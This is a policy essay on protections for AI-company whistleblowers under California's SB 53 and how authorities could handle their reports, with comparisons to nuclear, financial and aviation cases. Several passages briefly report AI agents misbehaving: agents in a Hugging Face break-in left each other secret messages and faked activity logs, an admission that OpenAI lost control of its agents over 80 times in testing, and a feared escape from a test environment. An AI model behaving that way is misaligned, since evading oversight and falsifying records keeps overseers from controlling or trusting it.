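Aschenbrenner said in a podcast interview that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with board members. He said the alleged leak was a document about safety planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than just warning him. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

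If a court believed Aschenbrenner, his internal report would clearly be a contributing factor in his dismissal. By his account, the outside document gave OpenAI a reason to discipline him, and the report made the punishment worse. SB 53 did not exist in 2024, so he would have needed to show under section 1102.5 that he was reporting a breach of law. Today, if the company was not carrying out the weight-security measures that SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework, he could point to that failure.

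The other dismissal came in January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said that the firing was unrelated to her concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Her concerns probably did not involve a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so she would need to connect them to a specific law, perhaps one of California's rules on chatbots and children.

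Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove the executive's dismissal was retaliation. That somewhat overstates the difficulty, since the contributing-factor test exists for cases where an employer gives another reason. But outsiders and her former colleagues can't tell whether she was dismissed in retaliation. Someone deciding whether to report a danger at OpenAI has seen several people who raised concerns lose their jobs, and it would be natural to hesitate even if every dismissal was justified.

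### Why protected employees stay silent

Many AI employees will speak publicly when the risk to them is low. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition about slowing AI development. The signers revealed no secrets and signed alongside hundreds of colleagues, whereas a person who reports a specific danger may be alone and usually has to accuse their employer of something.

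Equity deters employees from reporting. An employee who expects large gains from unvested shares can avoid the risk of losing them by waiting a few months to report, but a frontier model may be in use by then. The shares may also make employees less willing to believe bad news about the company, though this is hard to measure.

Foreign staff who are dismissed may have to leave the country before a court decides their claim. A worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled employees, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Even a strong claim is unlikely to finish in that time. A temporary order under SB 53 might solve the problem if it restored the job, but might not if it restored only the pay.

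Finding another job can also be difficult, because few organisations do frontier safety work and people move among them. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Balesni helped to found the safety lab Apollo Research, and Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. A reputation for breaking confidences could follow someone to most of the places they would want to work. The law is little help here, since a company rarely has to explain why it didn't hire someone. But many people in this small community admire whistleblowers, so a report could also help a career, particularly at non-profits.

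Some employees doubt their own judgement. Evidence about AI risk often consists of an odd test result or a few worrying logs, and a colleague on another team may know a harmless explanation. The engineer who thought a model could escape its test environment might reasonably doubt that conclusion after managers disagreed. The "reasonable cause" standard protects employees who make honest mistakes, but raising a false alarm with the attorney general would still be embarrassing.

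Many employees may also not know the law. AIWI wrote that the people it surveyed at frontier companies were "consistently unaware" of their rights and of their companies' internal reporting channels. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's whistleblowing procedures. This discomfort makes sense, since asking how to report a problem suggests that the person has found one.

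The survey is weak evidence about how common this is. AIWI's post gives a few reworded quotations but no sample size or percentages, and the survey was still open when the post was published. People who answer a whistleblower group's survey may also be unusually worried about their employers. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required companies to tell covered employees about their rights, so awareness may have improved. A short anonymous survey of a random sample of staff would show whether awareness has improved. AIWI suggests a stricter version, in which 90 percent of sampled employees would have to correctly answer 80 percent of questions about their reporting options.

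### Where employees can get advice

Several organisations now help insiders before they report. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets them put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. This can help an engineer who is unsure whether she has read the logs correctly, provided she can describe the problem in general terms. Amber Scorah, who wrote the *Fortune* article with Koch, co-founded Psst, a non-profit that lets tech workers store information in an encrypted "safe". Its lawyers can then look for others with similar concerns, so that they can come forward together. Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit law firm, offers free legal representation.

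Some governments advise workers themselves. The Netherlands has a public Whistleblowers Authority that gives free, confidential advice, and AIWI recommends that California consider something similar. An official adviser could tell employees whether SB 53 covers them, which is hard to work out from the statute alone.

Like METR, these services are not among the permitted recipients listed in SB 53 or section 1102.5, so an employee who sends one of them a confidential test report could lose her job for it. She should speak to a lawyer first, because lawyers must keep what she tells them confidential and federal trade secret law allows her to show them secrets when she suspects a violation of law. If she then writes to a manager or the attorney general, she will have a protected report on record before any dispute about what she told other people.

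Advice can do less to overcome insiders' lack of trust in the authorities. AIWI wrote that, in its preliminary results, "extremely low percentages" of insiders trusted the government to act quickly and knowledgeably on a report, especially one about a complex topic. One insider said they would not try to contact a regulator unless they knew the right person or agency.

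## What can an authority do with a report once it arrives?

Insiders have some reason to doubt that officials would act on a report. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The survey is weak evidence, but SB 53 does not require California to investigate an employee's report or even reply to it. The law requires a large developer to send monthly updates to an employee who uses its internal channel, but it places no such duty on the Attorney General.

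### Following a report through California

Suppose the virologist calls the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline about the filter her colleagues can get past in minutes. California created the hotline for reports of lawbreaking, and SB 53 lets covered employees use it for danger reports too. According to LawAI, the Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. That works well for a complaint about unpaid wages, because a state agency enforces the wage laws. But no California agency licenses or inspects AI models, so the Attorney General's own lawyers would probably have to handle the virologist's report.

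An authority would want to know whether the company had broken a law. Under California's SB 53, if a large developer said in its safety framework that it would test every filter against expert attackers and then skipped the test, the Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies if the developer makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to publish a required document or fails to report an incident. Only the Attorney General can bring these cases. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but SB 53 sets no penalty for them.

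The Attorney General may also pass a covered employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. SB 53 requires him to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before he does. This provision does not mention the risk to the employee, although the section on yearly summaries does. An official might therefore comply with SB 53 even if forwarding the virologist's letter with her name on it ended her career.

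### When the danger breaks no law

If the company has kept all its promises, the Attorney General can do much less. LawAI finds that he has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation. He could forward the report or ask the company to explain itself, but SB 53 gives him no power to make it improve the filter or delay a model.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI will test how far older laws can address dangers that no AI law mentions. Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026. He served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued on November 16. The suit seeks money and a court order to stop the risky activities, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For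 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). One of its two grounds is public nuisance, a broad rule against conduct that harms or obstructs a considerable number of people. If the court accepts that unsafe testing is a nuisance, Bonta will have a way to act on some of these dangers. But he sued after a break-in with a known victim, and he would find it much harder to persuade a judge to stop a release on the basis of a virologist's prediction of an outbreak.

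The case also shows why officials need insiders even when they can issue subpoenas. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. An employee could tell the Attorney General's lawyers which logs exist and who wrote them, which would help them spot an incomplete answer.

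An employee could also fill gaps left by the outside investigators. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research looked at only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident.

Nothing public indicates that an employee's report prompted Bonta's investigation. The title of his complaint does not cite SB 53's penalty section, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. A complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, could lead to one, and is covered in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group says OpenAI has not published risk assessments it committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. Outsiders could notice that the documents were missing, but they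 would probably need an insider to learn whether OpenAI had done the assessments at all.

California may soon have more rules to enforce. In September, Newsom ordered agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. If those standards become binding, more of the dangers that employees report will also be violations.

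### The companies' own reports go to another office

AI companies send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. An earlier version of SB 53 would have had the Attorney General run that reporting system too, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The change makes some sense, since an emergency office is better prepared for a sudden disaster than a team of litigators, but it means that neither office receives all the reports.

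Suppose a company tells the emergency office in its quarterly summary that its internal models pose little risk, while an employee tells the Attorney General the opposite. An official who saw both would know that something needed checking. SB 53 lets the two offices pass on incident reports and employees' reports. It does not expressly let them pass on the quarterly summaries, and it requires the emergency office to restrict access to the summaries to staff with a "specific need to know". The Attorney General could probably subpoena the summary from the company, but would first have to suspect that it was worth reading.

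The emergency office has also read its remit narrowly. Jonathan Snow, an official there, said at an August hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. That is debatable, because the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks like reportable deception, though according to a LawAI commentary, it is not clear that the break-in met the full definition. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

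Ganz and Koch hope the emergency office will write detailed requirements for companies' risk assessments, but the final text gives it little basis for doing so. The text requires the office to set up a way for companies to submit summaries, and largely lets the companies decide what the summaries contain.

### The Attorney General's first yearly summary

From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must summarize covered employees' reports each year and send the summary to the legislature and the governor. No count of these reports was public in early December 2026.

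The summary should show whether anyone is using the new protection, and perhaps what kinds of danger they report. It will not name companies or employees. It covers only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so a backlog could go unnoticed. It also leaves out warnings that employees gave only to managers or federal officials, and reports of violations from staff who are not covered employees. SB 53 does not require the summary to include how many reports proved correct or what the state did about them.

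A low number of reports will be hard to interpret. If the Attorney General counts two, companies may be handling problems well, or employees may be too frightened or too poorly informed to report them. Low numbers also limit how much he can safely publish. If he writes that one person reported a biological danger, a company with a small virology team may guess who it was.

He could make the summary much more useful by adding how long each review took, how many reports led to a request for records, and how many his office confirmed. With so few reports, he might have to give some of these figures as ranges.

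### Who in Washington could judge a technical report?

If the virologist preferred to warn a "federal authority", she would have to choose among offices that each have only part of what she needs. LawAI notes that no federal body has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

| Office | What it could contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Staff who test frontier models | Power to demand records or impose penalties |
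| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Power to demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices | A general remit over dangerous models |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Power to demand records; rewards for tips | Jurisdiction, unless the report concerns investors or securities |
| FBI | Criminal investigators and search warrants | Grounds to investigate without a suspected crime or security threat |
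| National Nuclear Security Administration | Cleared nuclear-weapons experts | Regulatory power over AI companies |

CAISI is best placed to understand the whistleblower's evidence. It is also probably a "federal authority" under SB 53, which does not require the authority to be a regulator. But CAISI tests companies' models by agreement, so a company that disliked its questions could stop cooperating. The FTC has stronger legal powers and some interest in the subject. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the FTC is likely to escalate its probe into OpenAI and other developers. A sensible arrangement would let CAISI judge the evidence and the FTC demand more. The regulator that three bills in Congress would create could do both.

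To handle the virologist's report, a team would need someone who can test a model, a biologist who can tell whether its instructions would work, and a lawyer who knows what the virologist may hand over. Most company test results are unclassified, so these people could begin without security clearances. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because federal law treats much of the information about their design as classified from the moment somebody creates it, even outside government. An official would need a special clearance to read a chat log in which a model produced such information. Clearances often take months, so an agency has to arrange them before the report arrives.

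Officials also need clearances to compare a company's finding with intelligence about what terrorists or foreign states can already do. Bonta's lawyers may not be allowed to see that comparison, even if they supplied the report.

### How the nuclear regulator handles workers' allegations

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has decades of experience with technical warnings from workers. It calls a worker's report an "allegation" until it has established whether the report is valid. Its usual procedure has five steps:

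1. A worker tells an inspector at the plant, calls a hotline or writes in. Whoever receives the allegation passes it to a coordinator, who logs it.
2. A review board of managers and technical staff, with lawyers and investigators where needed, judges how serious the problem would be if true and decides what to do. It normally meets within 30 days, and sooner if the danger is urgent.
3. The NRC writes back to the worker and restates each concern, so that the worker can correct any misunderstanding.
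4. Inspectors check the problem themselves, or the NRC asks the company to investigate and then evaluates its answer. A separate office investigates suspected deliberate wrongdoing.
5. The NRC tells the worker in writing what it found and why.

The NRC has received hundreds of allegations a year, according to its trend reports, and has typically confirmed only a minority of the concerns raised. Inspectors may find too little evidence, or the worker may have seen a real fault without knowing that engineers had already dealt with it, so the low confirmation rate doesn't show that most of the workers were careless or lying. The NRC accepts many unconfirmed reports so that it also receives the sound ones.

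Asking the company to investigate itself saves inspectors' time on minor problems, and the company often knows the equipment best. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally avoids this route if it would reveal the worker's identity or if the accused managers would run the inquiry, but it can make an exception when the danger is too urgent to wait.

California could copy the NRC's logging, review board and letters to the worker without a new law, but the inspections would be much harder to copy. NRC inspectors can enter a plant and compare a pump or a weld with a written standard, and the agency can order the plant to shut down. Bonta's staff have no right to enter an AI lab, and experts do not yet agree on how hard a filter should be to defeat.

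### What the SEC did with Harry Markopolos's warnings

Legal powers are of little use if officials don't check what they hear. Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying old clients with new clients' money while pretending to invest it. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a Boston investment firm, tried to copy Madoff's strategy for his employer and concluded that nobody could honestly earn such steady returns. He was an outside expert and didn't work for Madoff, but like an employee whistleblower, he had to persuade officials to take technical evidence seriously.

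Harry Markopolos took his analysis of Bernard Madoff's returns to the SEC's Boston office in 2000 and again in 2001. In 2005 he sent the agency a memo titled *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, listing about 30 warning signs. One was that Madoff's supposed strategy would have needed more stock-index options than existed on the exchange. An official could have checked this against market records without Madoff's help.

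The SEC's New York office opened an investigation in 2006. According to a 2009 report by the agency's inspector general, the staff assigned to it were inexperienced and did not properly understand the memo. They distrusted Markopolos partly because he was neither an employee of Madoff's nor an investor, and they suspected he wanted a reward. They caught Madoff contradicting himself but mostly relied on him to explain the contradictions.

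Madoff gave the investigators his account number at the clearing house, which held securities for the market. He later said he had expected them to call it and discover that he was not making the trades. They never made that check, which would have exposed him. Madoff registered as an investment adviser, as the staff had asked, and the SEC closed the case without finding the fraud. He confessed in December 2008, after the financial crisis led clients to try to withdraw more money than he had. Their statements showed about $65 billion, most of it fictitious.

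The SEC's inspector general counted six substantive complaints about Madoff over 16 years and found no evidence that senior officials had blocked the inquiries. The inquiries failed because people without the right expertise asked Madoff whether the accusations were true, and no one insisted on records that he did not control.

An AI regulator could easily repeat this mistake. If an engineer reports that a model can escape its test environment, the company will probably have a confident, technical reply. An official who cannot evaluate the reply will be tempted to accept it.

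### Telling a false alarm from a sound one

Ziosi and co-authors write that California still has to decide, among other design choices, how to triage information about AI incidents. The state shows small signs of building the expertise to do this. The Attorney General's office has said it is hiring an AI expert, according to Ganz and Koch, and one of Ziosi's co-authors has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services.

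Before assessing the reporter's credibility, officials should ask how much harm would follow, and how soon, if the report were true. They can then ask what she saw, what she inferred, and which record would settle the matter. For example, a reporter may correctly read a log that shows an AI agent breaking into a power station without knowing that the power station was simulated. Network records from the same hour would show whether the agent had reached a real system.

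An authority can often check a claim about a released model without asking the company. The virologist says people can get past the filter in minutes, so CAISI could have its own experts try. If they succeed, her motives and seniority no longer matter much. If they fail, she may still be right, because they might not know the method, so CAISI should ask her for it.

Claims about internal models are harder to check, because officials would need the company's logs or access to the model. They should hear the company's explanation, which may well be correct, but check it against raw records or with a second employee or an outside evaluator. In the Madoff case, the clearing house was an equivalent independent source for investigators.

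Checking reports would probably not take a prohibitive amount of time. If each initial check took two working days and only one report in 20 proved sound, officials would spend 40 working days for each real danger they found, which is a small effort if the danger could kill more than 50 people.

Triage is harder when reporting is easy and potentially profitable. The SEC received about 25,000 whistleblower tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. California is unlikely to receive that many reports from covered employees, because SB 53 covers few people and offers no reward. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is more likely to receive a large number, since anyone may submit an incident report through the portal described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

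### Keeping the report and the reporter secret

Section 1102.7 of California's Labor Code requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity, the employer's identity and the information confidential during the initial review. LawAI's claim that the state's external channels have no confidentiality requirements is therefore slightly too strong. But the law is unclear about what happens after the initial review, when officials start to question the company and the caller is most at risk.

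SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, so a journalist or a rival company cannot use such a request to obtain the virologist's letter. A product engineer who reports a broken safety framework under section 1102.5 would have to rely on California's more general exemption for investigation files. If the state passes either report to Washington, the federal copy falls under federal records law, which has its own exemptions for trade secrets and confidential sources. Federal officials who disclose a trade secret without authority can face criminal charges.

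Confidentiality rules will not help much if an official's questions reveal the source. Bonta's lawyers could protect the source of a test result by asking the company for every test of that kind over several months. They would have more to read, but they would also be more likely to find related problems.

Dangerous details need to be handled separately from the initial report. The virologist can explain that the filter fails without including the steps for making a virus in her first message. The office could then arrange a secure transfer and show the full evidence only to the experts who have to judge it. To arrange this with an anonymous reporter, officials need a way to write back, which the European AI Office's tool provides. If a caller to California's hotline leaves neither a name nor a number, officials may be unable to ask a question that would let an expert confirm the warning.

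## How early have insiders warned in other industries?

An insider's warning helps a government only if officials can still act on it. Lead time is the period between an insider's first report of a danger and the point when the danger causes harm or others discover it. Researchers have studied thousands of insiders' reports about fraud, because courts and agencies keep good records of them. There are hardly any comparable statistics for physical dangers, so the evidence on those comes mostly from investigations after disasters.

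### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studies 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, including Enron and WorldCom. The researchers drew these from 2,171 class actions that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004, leaving out suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, since those were probably frivolous. For each fraud, they read about 800 news articles to work out who first brought it to light.

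In about 30 percent of cases the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 percent of the rest, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

These figures probably understate employees' contribution, because the economists credited whoever set off the scandal. They credited the Enron case to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower. If an employee had secretly tipped off a reporter, the reporter got the credit.

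Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. That is higher than the rate in Beri and Baker's sample of famous cases. But *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) points out that the 82 percent is based on only 17 people.

Dey and colleagues used a much larger sample, drawn from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets a private citizen sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. The employee reported no retaliation in only 21 percent of cases and alleged a dismissal in more than a third. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, so they may be exaggerated.

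The long-term damage looked smaller. Whistleblowers earned about $5,500 to $6,500 a year less than similar colleagues at the same company, and the gap was still there ten years later. However, the researchers inferred income from each person's neighbourhood, so they would have missed a large pay cut if the person stayed in the same house.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, has data on how long frauds last. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on investigators' descriptions of 2,402 cases in which people cheated the organisation they worked for. Tips exposed 43 percent of these frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so they exposed just under a quarter of all the frauds.

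The tips did not come especially early. Frauds revealed by a tip had typically run for 12 months, the same as the median for all cases, while those caught through surveillance or monitoring had run for six. Organisations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel caught frauds after 11 months, compared with 17 for those without one. The channel may not explain the whole difference, since an organisation that sets up a hotline probably has better auditors too.

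ACFE's cases also differ from AI risks because the employer is usually the victim of the fraud, so it has good reason to welcome a tip. An AI company may be less willing to hear that its new model is dangerous, because it might then have to delay a product.

### Do protection and rewards bring more reports?

Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 18 percent of frauds before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, and 13 percent afterwards. They concluded that the Act's ban on retaliation had not made employees more willing to come forward. They suggest that job protection does little for an employee whose colleagues shun them, and nothing if the company goes bankrupt once the fraud is exposed.

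I would not put much weight on that decline, because only 27 of the cases came from employees. The employees' share could also have fallen even if just as many of them spoke up, since Congress changed the rules for auditors at the same time and the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent. Still, nothing in the study suggests that protection made a large difference, which should worry legislators who are relying on it alone.

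The evidence for rewards is better. Dyck and colleagues compared healthcare with all other industries. False Claims Act rewards are often available in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent elsewhere. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for regulated industries and for companies with fewer layers of management. A smaller share of suits were frivolous in healthcare, so the rewards do not seem to have attracted many baseless claims.

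But healthcare workers may differ from other workers in ways that nobody measured. Dey and colleagues avoided this problem by studying three rulings by federal appeals courts in different parts of the United States, which increased what whistleblowers could expect to earn under the False Claims Act. Each ruling bound only the courts in its region, so the researchers could compare that region with the rest of the country before and after the ruling. Their data covered more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012.

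Whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more suits where the rewards rose. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit, which the researchers take as a sign that the information was worth pursuing. The share of suits that the department joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 percent. The share of whistleblowers who had first raised the problem internally did not fall, although companies often complain that rewards encourage staff to bypass internal channels.

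Rewards therefore seem to bring in somewhat more reports without lowering their quality, which was not high to begin with. An earlier version of the study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), reported that only 30 percent of the suits settled. Some of the others may have described real frauds that the employee could not prove, but officials still had to read them all.

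Rewards may also prevent misconduct. Research described in Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* found that the whistleblower section of the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's reward programme, reduced the likelihood of corporate fraud by 12 to 22 percent. If that is right, counting reports is a poor way to judge a programme, because one that deters misconduct may receive fewer reports.

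### Why a share of the fine is a poor reward for AI warnings

The SEC pays whistleblowers who volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. They receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money the SEC collects. The SEC awarded more than $255 million to 47 people in fiscal year 2024 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024) and just over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). The total rose to more than $158 million across 65 awards in the year that ended in September 2026 (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026).

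Payments vary this much partly because they depend on what the SEC recovers. In fiscal 2025 one whistleblower explained complicated transactions to SEC staff, identified key witnesses and saved the staff a great deal of time, but received nothing because the SEC had collected no money in the case. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) puts monetary relief from SEC cases in fiscal 2026 at about $1.1 billion, a continued decline, so future rewards may shrink too.

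An employee of an AI company who shows that it misled its investors can already claim one of these rewards. Congress or California could create a similar programme for AI safety, but it would miss many of the most important warnings. For example, a virologist who knows that people can get past a new model's filter in minutes would receive nothing if her employer had broken no law, because the reward is a percentage of the fine and there would be no fine.

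Even for a clear violation, the reward might be too small. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single violation would fall just short of the SEC's threshold for a reward. For two violations, the largest possible reward would be $600,000, less than the unvested equity that a typical Anthropic engineer could lose if fired after a year. The False Claims Act whistleblowers whom Dey and colleagues studied could expect about $140,000, roughly three years' pay for an ordinary employee but three months' pay for that engineer.

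Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine also rewards them for waiting. If the virologist speaks up early and the company repairs the filter, there may never be a violation to punish. If she waits until the company has broken several promises, the fine and her reward are larger. The SEC tries to counter this by paying less to people who delay unreasonably, and it cut eight awards for that reason in fiscal 2025.

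A government could instead pay a fixed sum for useful information, or replace a whistleblower's lost income. Officials would then have to decide whether a warning was useful when the harm had not happened and might never happen. That is harder than checking how much a company has paid.

### Two warnings that reached an authority

The table gives rough lead times for four well-documented safety cases. If a company or regulator acted before a disaster, the lead time ends when they acted.

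| Case | From the first known insider warning | From the time an authority heard |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai engines | Unclear | About 7 months to a large recall |
| Millstone nuclear plant | More than 3 years to the shutdown | About 2 years |
| *Challenger* | 6 months from an engineer's memo to the disaster | 5 months for the faulty seals; about 15 hours for the danger of launching in the cold |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Almost 3 years to the first crash | No insider warning is known to have reached the regulator before the first crash |

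Kim Gwang-ho, a veteran engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, believed the company was not doing enough about engines that could seize or catch fire. Hyundai had recalled some cars for the problem in 2015, but he thought many more were at risk. In August 2016 he took his evidence to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American regulator for car safety. Hyundai fired him that November, saying he had leaked trade secrets. The following spring, Hyundai and its affiliate Kia recalled about 1.2 million more cars in the United States.

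Kim's warning came too late for drivers whose engines had already failed, and the carmakers might have widened the recall without him. But the regulator valued his information enough to pay him more than $24 million in 2021, a year after the two companies agreed to penalties worth $210 million for recalling cars too slowly. The award was the first under a programme that Congress created for the car industry in 2015. Like the SEC, the regulator could pay him because the companies had broken a specific rule, the duty to recall unsafe cars promptly.

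George Galatis, an engineer at the utility that ran the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, also found a breach of the rules. In 1992 he noticed that the plant moved all of one reactor's fuel into a storage pool whenever it refuelled the reactor, although its safety analysis assumed that it would normally move only about a third. The extra hot fuel would have made a cooling failure more dangerous. Galatis pressed the company to deal with the problem for about 18 months, then went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency with the formal system for workers' allegations.

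The regulator had known about the practice for years but acted firmly only after Galatis and a campaign group petitioned it in 1995 and *TIME* put the story on its cover. The reactor shut for refuelling that November and never restarted. The plant's other two reactors also closed for more than two years while the company corrected safety problems. There was no accident, and nobody can say whether there would have been one.

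Dyck and colleagues include the plant's owner in their fraud sample. They cite the case as an example of an employee discovering misconduct while trying to keep a plant safe. Shareholders had sued the company over what it told them, so the same facts can be evidence of both a danger and a possible fraud.

### Two warnings that failed

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had worried about the seals since a cold launch a year earlier, when hot gas leaked past the first of two seals. On July 31, 1985, he warned the company's head of engineering in a memo that a seal failure could kill people. The company set up a team to work on the seals, but Boisjoly complained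 that it got too little support.

NASA also knew about the seals. A briefing to its headquarters in August 1985 concluded that flights could safely continue. The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Boisjoly and his colleagues recommended in a conference call that NASA not launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers on the call objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

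The presidential commission on the Challenger disaster found that the officials who made the final decision had not heard about the engineers' objections to launching in the cold. They might have listened, but the evidence was weaker than it looks in hindsight. One of the warmest launches had also shown a leak, and the engineers could not say at what temperature the seals would fail. All 24 earlier missions had returned safely. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later said that managers had wanted the engineers to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally the engineers had to prove it was safe.

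A ban on retaliation would not have solved this problem. Boisjoly and his colleagues warned NASA, a government agency, in time to stop the launch. But NASA was both the customer and the operator, it was under pressure to keep to its schedule, and no independent regulator could overrule it.

The Boeing 737 MAX was overseen by a regulator, but the warnings did not reach it. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues in an email whether the failure of one sensor could cause trouble. Boeing kept the design. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

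The engineer who asked about the sensor was one of the Boeing employees authorised to do certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In its 2020 report on the crashes, the House transportation committee criticised this arrangement because some of these employees had known of problems and not passed them on. In 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX told a colleague that the software was "running rampant" in a simulator, but he did not tell the FAA. Prosecutors later charged him with deceiving the agency, and a jury acquitted him.

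Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, gave a much clearer warning about a different problem. In June 2018 he urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted staff were making too many mistakes. Boeing did not halt production. Pierson wrote to the chief executive after the first crash and took his concerns to federal agencies after the second.

Pierson's complaints may not count as more than four months of warning, because official investigators blamed the crashes mainly on the software, its reliance on one sensor and the way crews had to respond. Pierson argues that factory defects contributed too. If the investigators are right, Boeing could have fixed everything he complained about and the planes might still have crashed.

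The FAA also failed to act on a warning from its own staff, who estimated after the first crash that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months later. An engineer who told the FAA about the sensor after that estimate would have been warning people who already knew the plane was dangerous.

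The law did little to encourage such a report. The aviation whistleblower statute, which the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would use as its model, then protected employees of airlines and their contractors. Congress did not expressly add employees of aircraft manufacturers until December 2020.

### The warnings nobody remembers

Cases like these give a misleading impression of how often insiders are right. After a disaster, investigators search through years of emails, and in a large company they will usually find someone who was worried. Nobody does the same search at companies where nothing went wrong, though it would probably turn up many similar emails.

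Suppose engineers in some industry raise 1,000 serious safety concerns over ten years, and 20 of them correctly predict a disaster that nobody prevents. A manager who receives one of these concerns can reasonably doubt it, since only 2 percent predict such a disaster, though checking it may still be worthwhile because a disaster would do so much harm. Someone who studies only the 20 disasters will see a warning before each one but not the other 980 concerns, and may therefore conclude that managers should always listen.

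Successful warnings can also go unnoticed by the public. In 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier concluded that a strong storm could bring down the new Citicorp tower in Manhattan, which his firm had worked on. He told the owner and the city, and welders reinforced the building at night, but the public did not learn of it until 1995. Decades after the repairs, engineers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology calculated that the diagonal winds he had feared were no more dangerous to the tower than winds blowing straight at one side. His warning may have saved thousands of lives or led to an expensive and unnecessary repair.

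Lead times are hard to interpret because when someone acts on a warning in time, there is no disaster to count back from. The long gaps between a memo and a crash all come from warnings that failed. We would learn from their average how long organisations can ignore a problem, but little about how early insiders usually speak up.

The fraud studies have a milder form of the same weakness. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see frauds that nobody caught or that companies stopped before the public heard of them. ACFE's investigators can only describe cases that somebody asked them to investigate.

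A regulator could get better evidence by tracking every report from the day it arrives, including those that seem wrong. It would have to account for people who send tips in bulk, since two people again supplied nearly half of the SEC's tips in fiscal 2025.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

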